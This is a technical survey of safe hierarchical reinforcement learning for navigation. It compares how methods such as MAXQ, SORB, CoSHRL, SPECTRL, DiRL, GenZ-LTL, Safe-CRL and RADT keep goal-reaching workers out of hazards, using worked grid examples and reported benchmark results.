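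Dietterich (2000) developed MAXQ in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, and it keeps the task's reward for each step in the worker's objective. The programmer divides a task into subtasks, such as driving a taxi to a given place. In each subtask, the worker maximises the original task reward plus a "pseudo-reward" that depends on where the subtask ends, typically 0 for the goal and about −100 for anywhere else. With the task reward from the table above, a MAXQ worker told to reach (4,0) chooses the detour, which scores −6, over the straight route, which scores −34. The manager needs to give only that one command and no longer has to discover the safe waypoints.

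However, the rewards used to learn a subtask don't count what happens after it ends. In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave a room by either of two doors and then reach a goal that is two steps from the upper door and six from the lower one. If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the robot takes the nearer door, even when this makes the whole trip longer. Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 fixes this, but the programmer has to know those values. The same problem would arise if there were a hazard beyond one of the doors. It doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state, but a position subgoal allows many end states, since the ant may arrive at any speed. A MAXQ worker is therefore penalized for a collision on the way to its waypoint, but not for arriving so fast that it collides on the next leg.

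Dietterich accepts this because subtasks that ignore their context are easier to reuse and can leave out much of the state. In the taxi problem, leaving out irrelevant variables reduced the number of stored values from 3,000 to 632. But a worker can't predict a penalty that depends on a variable it leaves out. Dietterich gives the example of a taxi that loses 20 points if it runs out of fuel. If the driving subtask leaves out the fuel level, he has the programmer assign the penalty to the top level, which decides when to refuel. This works when every move burns the same amount of fuel. If driving fast burned more, the driving subtask wouldn't learn to save it.

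Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, pay the worker according to whether things went better than the manager expected. Their manager chooses among learned skills, such as walking forward or turning right, instead of commanding destinations, but the bonus could be added to a subgoal reward. After the worker has run a skill for k steps, it receives at each of those steps

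r = (R + γV(s′) − V(s)) / k

where R is the task reward over the k steps, V is the manager's value function, and s and s′ are the states before and after. The part in brackets estimates the manager's "advantage", the amount by which the outcome beat its expectation. Unlike a MAXQ subtask, the worker gets credit for ending somewhere useful, because V(s′) covers what comes next.

The bonus is less precise about what happened on the way. Suppose a worker on the grid takes four steps towards the goal, crosses one hazard and ends at (3,1), collecting a total reward of −14. The manager's value estimate was −6 at the start and is −2 at (3,1). With no discounting, the advantage is −14 − 2 + 6 = −10, and each of the four steps receives −2.5, including the three that did no harm. Averaging over many attempts can separate good steps from bad ones, but only if the worker can tell the situations apart.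 The workers that Li and colleagues trained sensed only their own joints, not walls or bombs, so they couldn't learn to dodge a bomb, and the manager still had to steer them around it. This limited sensing also helped the skills transfer to a mirrored maze and a spiral one.

Li and colleagues also prove that when the worker learns to earn more of its bonus, the whole system's task return improves, provided that the two levels train in turn, each update improves that level's own objective, the discount factors are close to 1 and k is not too large. This guarantee accounts for harm only as much as the task reward penalizes it. In Ant Gather, for example, two more apples outweigh one more bomb. Their method outscored the alternatives on that task, but the score was average return, so it can't be used to work out how many bombs the ant hit.

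## Putting the bound in the command

The manager can limit what happens on the route even if the worker ignores hazards. It can choose subgoals that the worker happens to reach by routes with few hazards, which requires predicting those routes well. Alternatively, it can attach a condition to the command, such as "reach (4,0) without entering a hazard cell", but this has no effect unless something makes the worker follow the condition.

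### A manager that plans instead of learning

HIRO's manager learns from task reward which subgoals to issue. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) replaces the learned manager with a route planner called SORB. The worker trains first, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, so its value function gives minus the expected number of steps between any two states. SORB then builds a network of the states the agent visited during training, connecting two states if the predicted distance between them is below a cutoff. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path through this network, and the same worker travels from one waypoint on the path to the next.

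In two simple mazes, the worker alone reached nearby goals but failed at distant ones. With SORB's waypoints, it reached goals over 100 steps away with little drop in its success rate. However, the method is vulnerable to errors in the predicted distances. If the value function predicts a short distance between two states that are far apart, the shortest path on the map will probably run through that error, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a "wormhole". They trained several value networks on the same data and combined their predictions, which they found crucial when the agent had to navigate from images.

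SORB doesn't consider cost, so on the grid with three hazard cells between (0,0) and (4,0), it treats those cells like any others. A planner could use predicted costs as well as predicted distances, but it would be open to the same kind of error. If the cost critic underestimates the cost of a hazardous passage, the planner will tend to choose that passage because it looks like a low-cost shortcut.

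### Rejecting waypoints that cost too much

*Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) added a cost limit to this kind of planner. Its method, CoSHRL, starts by training a worker on random pairs of nearby states. The worker learns to make each trip in as few steps as possible, ignoring cost. Alongside the policy, CoSHRL learns two distributions for each pair of states, one for the length of the trip and one for its total cost. Each is a list of probabilities over possible values.

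The worker's policy then stays fixed, so these predictions can't go out of date as a learned manager's can.

The planner, ConstrainedRRT*, builds on a standard motion-planning method that grows a tree of waypoints outwards from the start. It repeats these steps:

1. Sample a new state close to the existing tree. The step has to be short because the learned estimates are reliable only between nearby states.
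2. Find the states already in the tree that could come just before the new one.
3. For each candidate, add up the cost distributions of every segment from the start to the new state, and discard the candidate if the total breaks the limit.
4. Connect the new state to whichever remaining candidate gives the shortest route from the start.
5. Check whether any neighbouring state would now have a shorter route through the new one, still within the limit, and reconnect it if so.

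Whenever a new state lies near the goal, the planner records the route to it. After a set number of repetitions, it returns the shortest recorded route, and the worker follows the waypoints. The planner checks the whole route so far against the limit, so nobody has to divide the limit among the segments. Training does not use the limit either, so a user can change it without retraining the worker.

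Suppose each hazard cell on the grid has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0. The worker's trip from (0,0) to (4,0) has a predicted cost of 3, so the planner rejects it. The trips from (0,0) to (0,1), from (0,1) to (4,1) and from (4,1) to (4,0) each have a cost of 0, so the planner can use them. CoSHRL attaches the cost to the pair of states, so it rejects the trip from (0,0) to (2,1), which crosses two hazards, but still accepts the one from (0,1) to (2,1). A learned manager might give up on (2,1) entirely because of the hazards on the first trip.

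### Conditional value at risk

A limit on expected cost permits rare, expensive runs. Lu and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must not run out of charge on a motorway, where a low average is little comfort. They limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is roughly the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. With α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and with α = 0.1 it is the average over the worst tenth. For a random total cost C, they define

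VaR_α(C) = the smallest k for which Pr(C > k) ≤ α

CVaR_α(C) = E[ C | C ≥ VaR_α(C) ]

and require CVaR_α(C) ≤ K, where K is the limit.

Suppose a route has two segments, and each costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If the segments are independent, the total is

| Total cost | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

The mean is 2. The worst tenth of runs consists of the 1% that cost 20 and another 9% that cost 10, so its average is (1 × 20 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 11. (The formula above gives 10.5, because it averages over all 19% of runs that cost 10 or more. The two versions agree when costs vary smoothly.)

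With a limit of 10 on the average of the worst tenth, the planner would accept the first segment, whose worst tenth averages exactly 10, and reject the second. A limit of 10 on the mean would allow ten such segments in a row.

The planner can't add the CVaR of each segment, since that would give 20 here instead of 11. It has to combine the full cost distributions, which is why CoSHRL learns them. The usual method, convolution, multiplies the probabilities of the separate costs and so assumes the segments are independent, which can be badly wrong. If wet floors cause the cost, and the whole building is wet on one day in ten, both segments incur a cost of 10 on the same days. The total is then 20 in 10% of runs, so the worst tenth averages 20, but the planner still calculates 11.

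### How often the limit held

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a maze with two hazardous areas. Each step inside them incurred a cost of 1. With the same trained worker and cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, 4%, 6% and 6% of runs exceeded the limit, respectively. Nearly all runs reached the goal. Two non-hierarchical methods with cost constraints almost never reached it, because it was too far away for them. A single goal-conditioned policy, without waypoints or constraints, succeeded less than 20% of the time.

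In this maze, the cost of each hazardous step is fixed, so the runs that exceeded the limit mostly reflect errors in the predicted cost. Lu and colleagues suggest that these errors grow the longer a route stays in a hazard.

They then made the cost of each hazardous step random (0, 1 or 2 with equal probability) and set a CVaR limit of 10 at three levels of α. The third column below gives the measured average over the worst fraction α, the quantity the limit applies to.

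| Planner | Mean cost | Average of worst fraction α | Runs costing over 10 | Mean path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 7.90 | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 6.68 | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 6.47 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB | 8.06 | – | 30.5% | 53.0 |

CoSHRL met the limit of 10 at the two looser settings. The limit applies to an average, so some runs can exceed 10 without breaking it. At the strictest setting, where the limit was meant to protect against the worst tenth of runs, those runs averaged 12.11. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the worker's critic, which stores a distribution as a fixed set of values and cuts off the long tail. This approximation is least accurate in the part of the distribution that a strict limit depends on.

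The loosest setting doesn't show much, because SORB would have passed it too: with no limit, the worst 90% of its runs had an average cost of 8.97. SORB's routes were also about 10% longer than CoSHRL's, so part of CoSHRL's advantage may come from better-placed waypoints rather than the limit. A fairer comparison would run CoSHRL's planner with the cost check switched off. The three CoSHRL rows are more informative, since only α changes between them. The share of runs with a cost above 10 fell from 16% to 7%, and the routes grew by less than one step on average.

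The last test used ViZDoom, a 3D game environment where the agent sees only first-person images. Lu and colleagues built a clover-shaped labyrinth with a hazard in the middle and only a narrow safe passage around it. With cost limits of 0, 4 and 8, CoSHRL exceeded the limit in 2%, 4% and 5% of runs, and it reached the goal in over 95%. SORB and the single goal-conditioned policy each exceeded a cost of 8 in more than half their runs. Each percentage comes from 100 runs, so the differences between CoSHRL's three rates could easily be due to chance. With the limit at 0, CoSHRL kept the agent out of the hazard entirely in about 98 of 100 runs, although its worker had never learned to avoid it.

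### What the theorem assumes

Lu and colleagues also prove that the planner's best route converges, as the number of samples grows, to the shortest one whose predicted cost is within the limit. Every route the planner returns also has a predicted cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the learned distance is the true length of the shortest path around obstacles, and the actual cost is sure to stay within the limit only if the cost predictions are accurate as well. Because the theorem is about the search, it is compatible with the 2% to 6% of runs that exceeded the limit when each hazardous step had a fixed cost.

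The learned distance also has to be a proper metric, so the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. That is reasonable for a point moving in a maze, but it fails for a robot on a slope or one already moving quickly towards B. If waypoints specify only positions, the worker may also arrive at one faster than it ever did in training, and its momentum may make the next segment's cost higher than predicted.

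The claim that the planner finds the best route seems too strong, because the tree stores only one route to each state. Suppose the limit is 10. A shortcut across one hazard costs 8, a detour around it costs nothing, and every route then has to cross a second hazard that costs 5. The only permitted route takes the detour. But once the planner finds the shortcut, it stores that as the route to every state between the two hazards, because the shortcut is shorter and its cost is within the limit. It then can't cross the second hazard, because the total would be 13. Unless the planner crossed the second hazard before finding the shortcut, it may never find the permitted route. The planner still checks the whole route before recording it, so this flaw makes it too cautious rather than unsafe.

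CoSHRL also relies on the worker to reach each waypoint, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If the worker misses one, it ends up somewhere the plan did not cover.

### Pruning a map for several robots

Feng, Parimi and Williams use a method closer to SORB in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They build a map from stored states and label each connection with a predicted distance and cost. The planner then deletes every connection whose distance or cost is above a cutoff and searches the remaining map.

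The cutoff applies to each connection separately, so it doesn't limit the total. With a cutoff of 1, the planner would accept a route with ten connections that cost 0.9 each, for a total cost of 9. CoSHRL would reject that route under any limit below 9. But the simpler check lets the planner delete the costly connections once and use the same map for every robot.

The method uses conflict-based search to plan for several robots. It finds a route for each robot separately, then looks for two robots that would be in the same place at the same time. If it finds a pair, it tries two alternatives, each banning one of the robots from that place at that time and replanning only that robot's route. It repeats this until no routes conflict.

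Unlike CoSHRL, the method also trains the worker to avoid cost. Feng and colleagues first train an unconstrained worker, whose critics supply the labels on the map, and then fine-tune a copy with a Lagrange multiplier. The fine-tuned copy follows the map, but the labels are estimates for the unconstrained worker. They probably overestimate cost, since the fine-tuned worker should be more careful, but they may underestimate how long the trips take.

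They tested single robots and groups of up to ten in four simulated homes, where the robots saw only camera images and received a cost for coming close to furniture. The table gives the mean cost for a single robot, averaged over the four homes.

| Problems | Unconstrained worker alone | SORB | Constrained worker alone | Pruned map and constrained worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
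| Medium | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Hard | 14.6 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 8.7 |

On the medium problems, constraining the worker saves about 0.4, and adding the pruned map saves another 1.5. On the hard problems, where start and goal are far apart, most of the improvement comes from constraining the worker, which saves 4.5 compared with 1.4 for adding the map. Feng and colleagues did not test the pruned map with an unconstrained worker, so we can't tell from these results how much the choice of waypoints helps by itself.

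In a simpler 2D map, the full method did no better than an unconstrained worker alone on easy and medium problems. With a single robot, its mean cost on easy problems was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for the worker. On hard problems, the full method's cost was 3.09, compared with the worker's 3.98.

The benefit was larger with more robots. In the hardest setting in one home, ten robots using SORB's map had a mean cost of 27.4 and a success rate of 62%. With the pruned map and the constrained worker, the cost fell to 13.9 and the success rate rose to 92%. Feng and colleagues think SORB's robots ran out of time because they spent so long rerouting around one another.

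### Writing the condition into the command

A planner that chooses waypoints has to break a dangerous trip into short, safe ones. A command that includes a condition can cover the whole trip at once. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, developed a small language for such commands, called SPECTRL. It has four constructions:

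- "achieve b" requires the agent to reach a state where b is true.
- "φ ensuring b" requires it to carry out φ while b stays true in every state.
- "φ₁; φ₂" requires φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" requires either one.

Here b is any test that a program can run on a state. The command for the grid is

```
achieve (reach (4,0)) ensuring (avoid H)
```

where H contains the hazard cells (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0). The straight route breaks the condition and the detour satisfies it. The designer can add further conditions with "and", such as "fuel > 0" or "speed < 1", provided that the state includes the fuel level and the speed. The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that the whole command comes true.

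The designer no longer has to set a penalty λ, whose right size would depend on the layout of the hazards. But the condition is all or nothing, so it can't express "at most two hazard cells" unless the state includes a counter. Lu and colleagues point to this difference between CoSHRL and the logical methods, in which a run can only succeed or fail.

### Turning the condition into reward

A reward of 1 for satisfying the command and 0 otherwise would give the agent very little to learn from, so SPECTRL replaces each test with a number that is positive when the test passes. "Reach x" becomes 1 minus the distance to x, and "avoid O" becomes the distance to O. "Achieve" takes the highest value along the route, and "ensuring" takes the lowest of all the values involved.

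On the grid, with distance measured as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, the detour scores 1 because it ends at the goal and never comes closer than one cell to a hazard. The straight route also reaches the goal, but its distance to H drops to 0, so it scores 0 and fails. A worker that stays at the start scores 1 − 4 = −3.

The straight route and standing still both fail the command, but the straight route scores higher. SPECTRL's final reward has the same ordering for a command like this one, because it gives partial credit for progress and ranks every run that finishes the listed subtasks above every run that doesn't. The ordering only matters when the worker can't learn the detour because time is too short or the gap too narrow. The robot then gets a higher reward for crossing the hazards than for stopping safely, so a designer who would prefer it to stop has to change the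 reward.

SPECTRL also adds a "task monitor", a record of which subtasks the agent has finished and how close it has come to breaking each condition. The policy receives this record along with the state. Without it, a robot that has to visit a place, come back and then go somewhere else couldn't tell which trip it was on.

In one test, an obstacle lay between a simulated robot and its goal, much like the hazards on the grid. Other tests added a fuel limit or up to five destinations in sequence. SPECTRL learned to satisfy each command at least 97% of the time. Another method for constrained tasks got worse when the command included both the obstacle and the fuel limit.

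### Planning with conditional commands

In SPECTRL, one training process has to learn the entire task. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents DiRL, a system that splits the work between a planner and a set of workers. DiRL turns the command into a graph. Each point is a region to reach, and each connection is a trip between two regions, with a set of permitted routes. An "ensuring" condition limits every connection to routes that satisfy it.

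DiRL trains a separate worker for each connection and rewards it for reaching the next region by a permitted route. It then runs the worker many times to estimate its probability of success, P, and gives the connection a weight of −log P. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. If one path has connections with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.95 and 0.7, the planner takes the first, because 0.72 is greater than 0.665. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the chance of satisfying the whole command is at least this product.

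The multiplication is sound because DiRL trains the second worker from the states in which the first one finishes, including speed if the state records it. CoSHRL trains its workers from random starting states, so it lacks this protection if waypoints leave out speed. DiRL also saves effort by training a worker only when the planner needs the weight of that worker's connection.

One test environment had nine rooms. The agent had to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then the top-right one, while avoiding an obstacle on the left side. No path led directly from the bottom-right room to the top-right. The planner could detect this only from the low success rate of the worker trained for that route. A larger version had 16 rooms and five commands of increasing length. None of the alternative methods could learn any command beyond the second, while DiRL learned all five, and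 the training it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

The planner treats a connection with P = 0.9 the same whether the worker times out or hits the obstacle in the other 10% of attempts, because a single probability doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. DiRL has no separate limit on violations, so it still returns the best available path even if that path breaks the condition 30% of the time. The method also needs to restart the environment from any state it has seen before, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot.

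### Who has to enforce the condition

CoSHRL's worker can ignore cost because the planner's commands never require it to do otherwise. In SPECTRL and DiRL, the condition affects behaviour only through the worker's training. Both also train for one command at a time, so a new condition requires new training. Later methods train one worker that can follow commands it has never seen, which makes it possible to test whether including a condition in the command is enough.

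Most of them use linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about sequences of events. It has symbols for "eventually", "always", "not" and "until", so the grid command becomes "not hazard until goal". *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a method that breaks any such command into subgoals, each with something to reach and a set of things to avoid. The manager issues one subgoal at a time.

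The worker's training treats the "avoid" part as a hard constraint. Its cost critic predicts the worst violation along the route instead of the total, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one crossing. The multiplier that weighs this prediction against reward varies with the state.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies the worker's sensor input. In one test environment, the robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour of zone. For the command "not yellow until blue", the method gives the worker the blue reading as "reach" and the yellow reading as "avoid". If several colours are forbidden, it combines their readings by taking the nearest distance in each direction. The worker therefore only has to learn to stay away from whatever appears in the "avoid" reading, and a new command can put any colour there.

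On 16 complex commands that the worker had not seen in training, GenZ-LTL succeeded at least 93% of the time and violated the conditions in at most 2% of runs. The strongest evidence comes from commands that never end, such as "keep visiting blue and green, and always avoid yellow". *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares GenZ-LTL on these commands with two earlier methods, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL. Both receive the same commands but use a threshold to steer the agent away from danger, rather than training with an explicit safety constraint. The table gives the range of violation rates across types of command.

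| Environment | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of letters | 47–56% | 21–37% | 1–3% |
| Robot among coloured zones | 23–46% | 17–34% | 4–5% |
| Robot arm | 18–25% | 3–6% | 0–1% |

The command specified what to avoid in all three methods, so including that condition was clearly not enough. The methods differ in other ways, and the benchmark comes from the group that developed GenZ-LTL, but the gap is too large to dismiss. When the group placed a forbidden zone directly between the robot and its goal, the hard constraint produced fewer violations than DeepLTL, even without the simplified sensing.

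As commands listed more regions to avoid, GenZ-LTL kept the lowest violation rate in the benchmark, but enforcing the condition lowered its success rate. Its policy also depends only on the current subgoal, so it may reach one place in a way that makes the next impossible. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) addresses this by making the worker's policy depend on the remaining subtasks as well. DeepLTL also takes later steps into account, but its success rate dropped on sequences longer than those it had trained on, while GenZ-LTL's stayed high.

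If the worker takes too long over a subgoal, GenZ-LTL's manager switches to another that would also satisfy the command, and the "avoid" part still applies throughout. If no such subgoal is left, the manager reports failure. But the worker can avoid only what the command lists, and Guo and colleagues leave it to the user to make sure the list is right.

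## Training the worker to count what happens on the way

In the tests of GenZ-LTL, naming a hazard in the command had little effect unless training also forced the worker to avoid it. With the right training, a worker could reach any subgoal safely, even if the manager ignored hazards when choosing it. But goal-conditioned workers often learn from relabelled runs, and ordinary relabelling does not account for harm.

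### A hazardous run as a model of success

Hindsight relabelling uses a run recorded under one goal as evidence about another. According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), this works because the commanded goal has no effect on physics.

Take the grid with hazards at (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0). The manager commands (4,0), and the worker goes right three times, then up, and runs out of time at (3,1). Relabelling replaces the goal with (3,1) and recalculates the rewards:

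| Cell entered | Reward for goal (4,0) | Reward for goal (3,1) | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (2,0) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (3,0) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (3,1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The new rewards are accurate, since no route reaches (3,1) in fewer steps. All four of the shortest routes earn −3, but only the one that goes up first avoids the hazards. The rewards therefore don't train the worker to choose that route over the other three.

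Goal-conditioned supervised learning, which skips the rewards and copies the relabelled actions, can do worse. If all four routes are equally common in the data, the worker's first step is to the right, into a hazard, 75% of the time. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises this method for learning only from successes, and adds negative feedback when a run misses its original goal. This would teach the worker that the run above was a bad way to reach (4,0). The run would still count as a good way to reach (3,1), because the negative feedback is for missing the original goal, not for doing harm.

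*GCHR* (2025) describes some versions of relabelling that use a random later state, rather than the last state, as the new goal. If that state were (2,0), the worker would practise walking into a hazard.

A designer who records the hazard cost in the last column can train a cost critic on relabelled runs. The critic learns from the cost of one stored step plus its own estimate of what the current worker would incur after that step. It can't add up the stored costs because the worker chose those actions while heading for (4,0) and might act differently if told to reach (3,1).

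### Learning from crashes alone

*Arrive and Survive* uses no cost signal, only the fact that a failure ends the run. Contrastive reinforcement learning rescales the states before a crash so that a short run counts as much as a long one. This rescaling hides a weight that Li and colleagues call the "survival mass", which is 1 − γᴸ for a run that fails after L more steps.

Their method, Safe-CRL, makes two corrections. While training the critic, it multiplies each example's loss by the survival mass, so runs that soon crash count for less. The critic then gives a better estimate of which goals tend to follow an action, but still not of how long the robot is likely to survive. The second correction supplies this when the policy chooses an action. The true value of an action is

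Q = Z × μ

where μ is the normalised likelihood of the goal and Z is the expected survival mass. The critic works with logarithms, so Safe-CRL adds log Z to its score.

In the earlier example, a run that crashes after 10 steps has a survival mass of about 0.10, and one that lasts 200 steps has a survival mass of about 0.87. If the actions that lead to these runs both have μ = 0.3, the uncorrected method scores the actions equally, but their true values are 0.03 and 0.26.

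A small extra network learns Z. For each stored state and action, the algorithm draws a random number of steps, 100 on average, and labels the example 1 if the robot survived longer than that and 0 if it failed sooner. The designer does not have to specify how bad a failure is.

Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with Scaling-CRL, the same method without the corrections, on 12 simulated tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The table gives results for five of the tasks, with Scaling-CRL first in each pair. "Goals reached" is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at least once.

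| Task | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car among moving obstacles | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant on open ground | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant in the largest maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 6% → 32% |
| Humanoid among large pitfalls | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

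Survival and time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks. The share of goals reached rose in seven and fell in five, all of them ant tasks. Li and colleagues say that time at the goal rose substantially even where the robot reached fewer goals. That matters if the robot's job is to stay at its destination, but a manager often only needs the worker to reach one subgoal before issuing the next. For that purpose, the drop from 62% to 52% in the largest maze is a real loss, although a manager also can't do much with an ant that falls over after 300 steps.

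In the two tasks closest to a hierarchy, the robot gets a new goal whenever it reaches the current one. The corrections lengthened survival by 14% and 18% in these tasks, but by only 5% and 2% when Li and colleagues kept the goal fixed. The difference makes sense because a robot that has to keep moving after it arrives has more chances to crash.

For the humanoid on open ground, reweighting the critic's examples alone raised time at the goal from 14 steps to 28, while adding log Z alone raised it to 289. Using both raised it to 297. Most of the lost time at the goal therefore seems to come from ignoring survival when choosing actions, and much less from the relabelled examples.

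Safe-CRL has nothing to learn from on the grid, because the run continues after the worker crosses a hazard. A designer could end each training run at the first hazard cell, as the pitfall tasks do with hazards that the robot could otherwise pass through. But this treats every hazard as fatal, which is right for a cliff and too strict for a wet floor. Another weakness is that Z depends on the state and action but not on the goal. If an action is dangerous only on the way to one goal, Z averages that risk with the lower risk of trips to other goals.

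### Relabelling the hazards as well

A reach-avoid objective asks the worker to reach its goal without entering a forbidden set of states H on the way. In its strict form, the worker maximises

Pr( ‖φ(s_T) − g‖ ≤ δ for some T, and s_t ∉ H for all t ≤ T )

so a faster arrival can never make up for entering H.

Kevin Li and Marinka Zitnik argue in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* that a worker can learn such behaviour through more relabelling. A designer who relabels a run as an attempt to reach (3,1) can also relabel it as an attempt to avoid any region the worker missed. The run in the first table never entered (1,1), so it is a successful example of "reach (3,1), avoid (1,1)". It is also a failed example of "reach (3,1), avoid (2,0)", because it entered (2,0).

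The RADT method trains on both successes and failures. It takes runs from a policy that acts at random and turns each run's last state into its goal. It then places boxes at random in the state space and labels the run a success if it stayed outside them all. Finally, it copies the run and draws new boxes until the label flips. Each run then appears twice with identical states and actions, once as a success and once as a failure, so only the boxes can explain the difference in labels.

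A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict the next action in these runs. Its input starts with the success label, the boxes and the goal. When the robot is in use, the label is always set to "success", and the user can list any number of boxes of any size. A box can limit any variable in the state, so the user could forbid high speeds as well as places.

Li and Zitnik compared RADT with three methods on a simulated robot arm that must reach a point while avoiding a box. The arm can pass through the box, so the training data includes violations. AM-Lag penalises cost with a Lagrange multiplier, RbSL switches to a second policy when the risk is high, and WGCSL imitates relabelled runs without explicitly accounting for the box. The table shows the share of steps spent inside the box, with the share of goals reached in brackets.

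| Box width | RADT | AM-Lag | RbSL | WGCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5% (99%) | 1% (95%) | 36% (99%) | 46% (100%) |
| 0.20 | 16% (98%) | 26% (96%) | 57% (100%) | 59% (100%) |
| 0.24 | 41% (100%) | 46% (96%) | 70% (100%) | 73% (99%) |

RADT trained only on boxes up to 0.16 wide, while Li and Zitnik retrained the other methods for every width. AM-Lag did better at the width in RADT's training range, and RADT did better at the larger ones. This is good evidence that RADT generalises, but an arm that spends 41% of its steps in a forbidden box isn't safe by any ordinary standard.

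In a U-shaped maze with one forbidden region, RADT spent 1.5% of its steps in that region, compared with 2.3% for RbSL and 2.5% for AM-Lag. When RADT was trained with three regions and tested with seven, it and AM-Lag both spent 12.7% of their steps in forbidden regions, though RADT reached slightly more goals. With 15 regions, RADT avoided them less well than a retrained AM-Lag.

Li and Zitnik use the share of steps spent in hazards instead of the total because the total can favour a worker that goes straight through a hazard. However, the share can favour a worker that takes a longer route, even if it enters more hazards. On the grid, a four-step trip through one hazard scores 25%, while a 20-step trip through two scores 10%.

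The strongest support for their argument comes from removing parts of the method. Without the relabelled boxes, the arm was much worse at avoidance but reached about as many goals. Training only on successful examples, without the label, was also far worse than training on both successful and failed ones. Safe-CRL also had to recover information about failure that ordinary relabelling leaves out. Both methods keep relabelled goals, and the problem in both cases is relabelling that records only success.

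RADT and Safe-CRL handle different kinds of harm. RADT needs someone to draw the forbidden region when the robot is in use, but the harm doesn't have to end the run. Safe-CRL needs no description of the hazard, but it learns only from failures that stop the robot. Safe-CRL therefore suits falls, which are easy to detect but hard to draw as a box, while RADT is better for a construction zone that a car can drive through. Neither handles total energy use without changes, because no single state is forbidden and nothing crashes.

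### A constrained worker under a manager

Neither method has a manager. Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann (2023) add one in *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The manager plans, and only the worker, which controls the robot, learns to satisfy the safety constraint.

The manager on the grid could command (4,0) and leave the detour to the worker, as it could with a MAXQ worker. A new manager could use the same worker without learning about the hazards. The worker's problem is also easier, because a hazard comes only a few steps after the action that led to it.

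In simulation, Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues found that their system kept its performance while respecting the constraints, where a non-hierarchical policy got worse as it tried to prioritise safety. *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version by the same group, which placed a safety layer on the worker and had a similar advantage. These comparisons support using a hierarchy when there are constraints, but they are weaker evidence on whether the worker is the right level to constrain, since testing that would require a comparison with the same hierarchy constrained at the top.

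*Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023) describes a method that also enforces the limit at the lower level, through the intrinsic reward. The method outperformed existing constrained and hierarchical methods on many benchmark problems. Gorbov and colleagues constrain both levels, so that the manager also learns to choose safe subgoals.

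SPEIS, a method from 2024, trains a policy to reach distant goals within a cost limit, while a second policy suggests subgoals to help it explore. After training, the constrained policy runs without the second one. In simulated driving and robot navigation, SPEIS had fewer collisions than competing methods and a success rate 80% higher than the best of them. If that holds up, subgoals can make a constrained policy easier to train even when the finished system has no manager. But a SPEIS policy has to plan the whole trip itself, while a constrained worker under a manager only has to plan as far as the next subgoal.

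### Earlier attempts to make skills safe

The idea of training the lower level to act safely predates these systems. In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) penalised each option (a learned skill with its own stopping rule) for the variance of its prediction errors, because they thought an agent should avoid situations whose value it can't predict.

The test was a grid of four rooms with some slippery cells. Entering a slippery cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15, and entering an ordinary cell gave 0. The averages are equal, so a standard learner has no reason to avoid the slippery cells, but the penalty gave the options a reason to. The penalty wouldn't help with the hazards in the earlier grid example, where crossing one has a perfectly predictable effect on the worker's reward. It also leaves the stopping rule unchanged, so it doesn't discourage an option from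 ending somewhere dangerous for the next one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that an option will lead to a safety violation. On a simulated road map with a school and a military zone, this method led to 87% fewer violations during learning than the same type of learner without a safety mechanism, and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian version. Training the critic beforehand brought violations close to zero.

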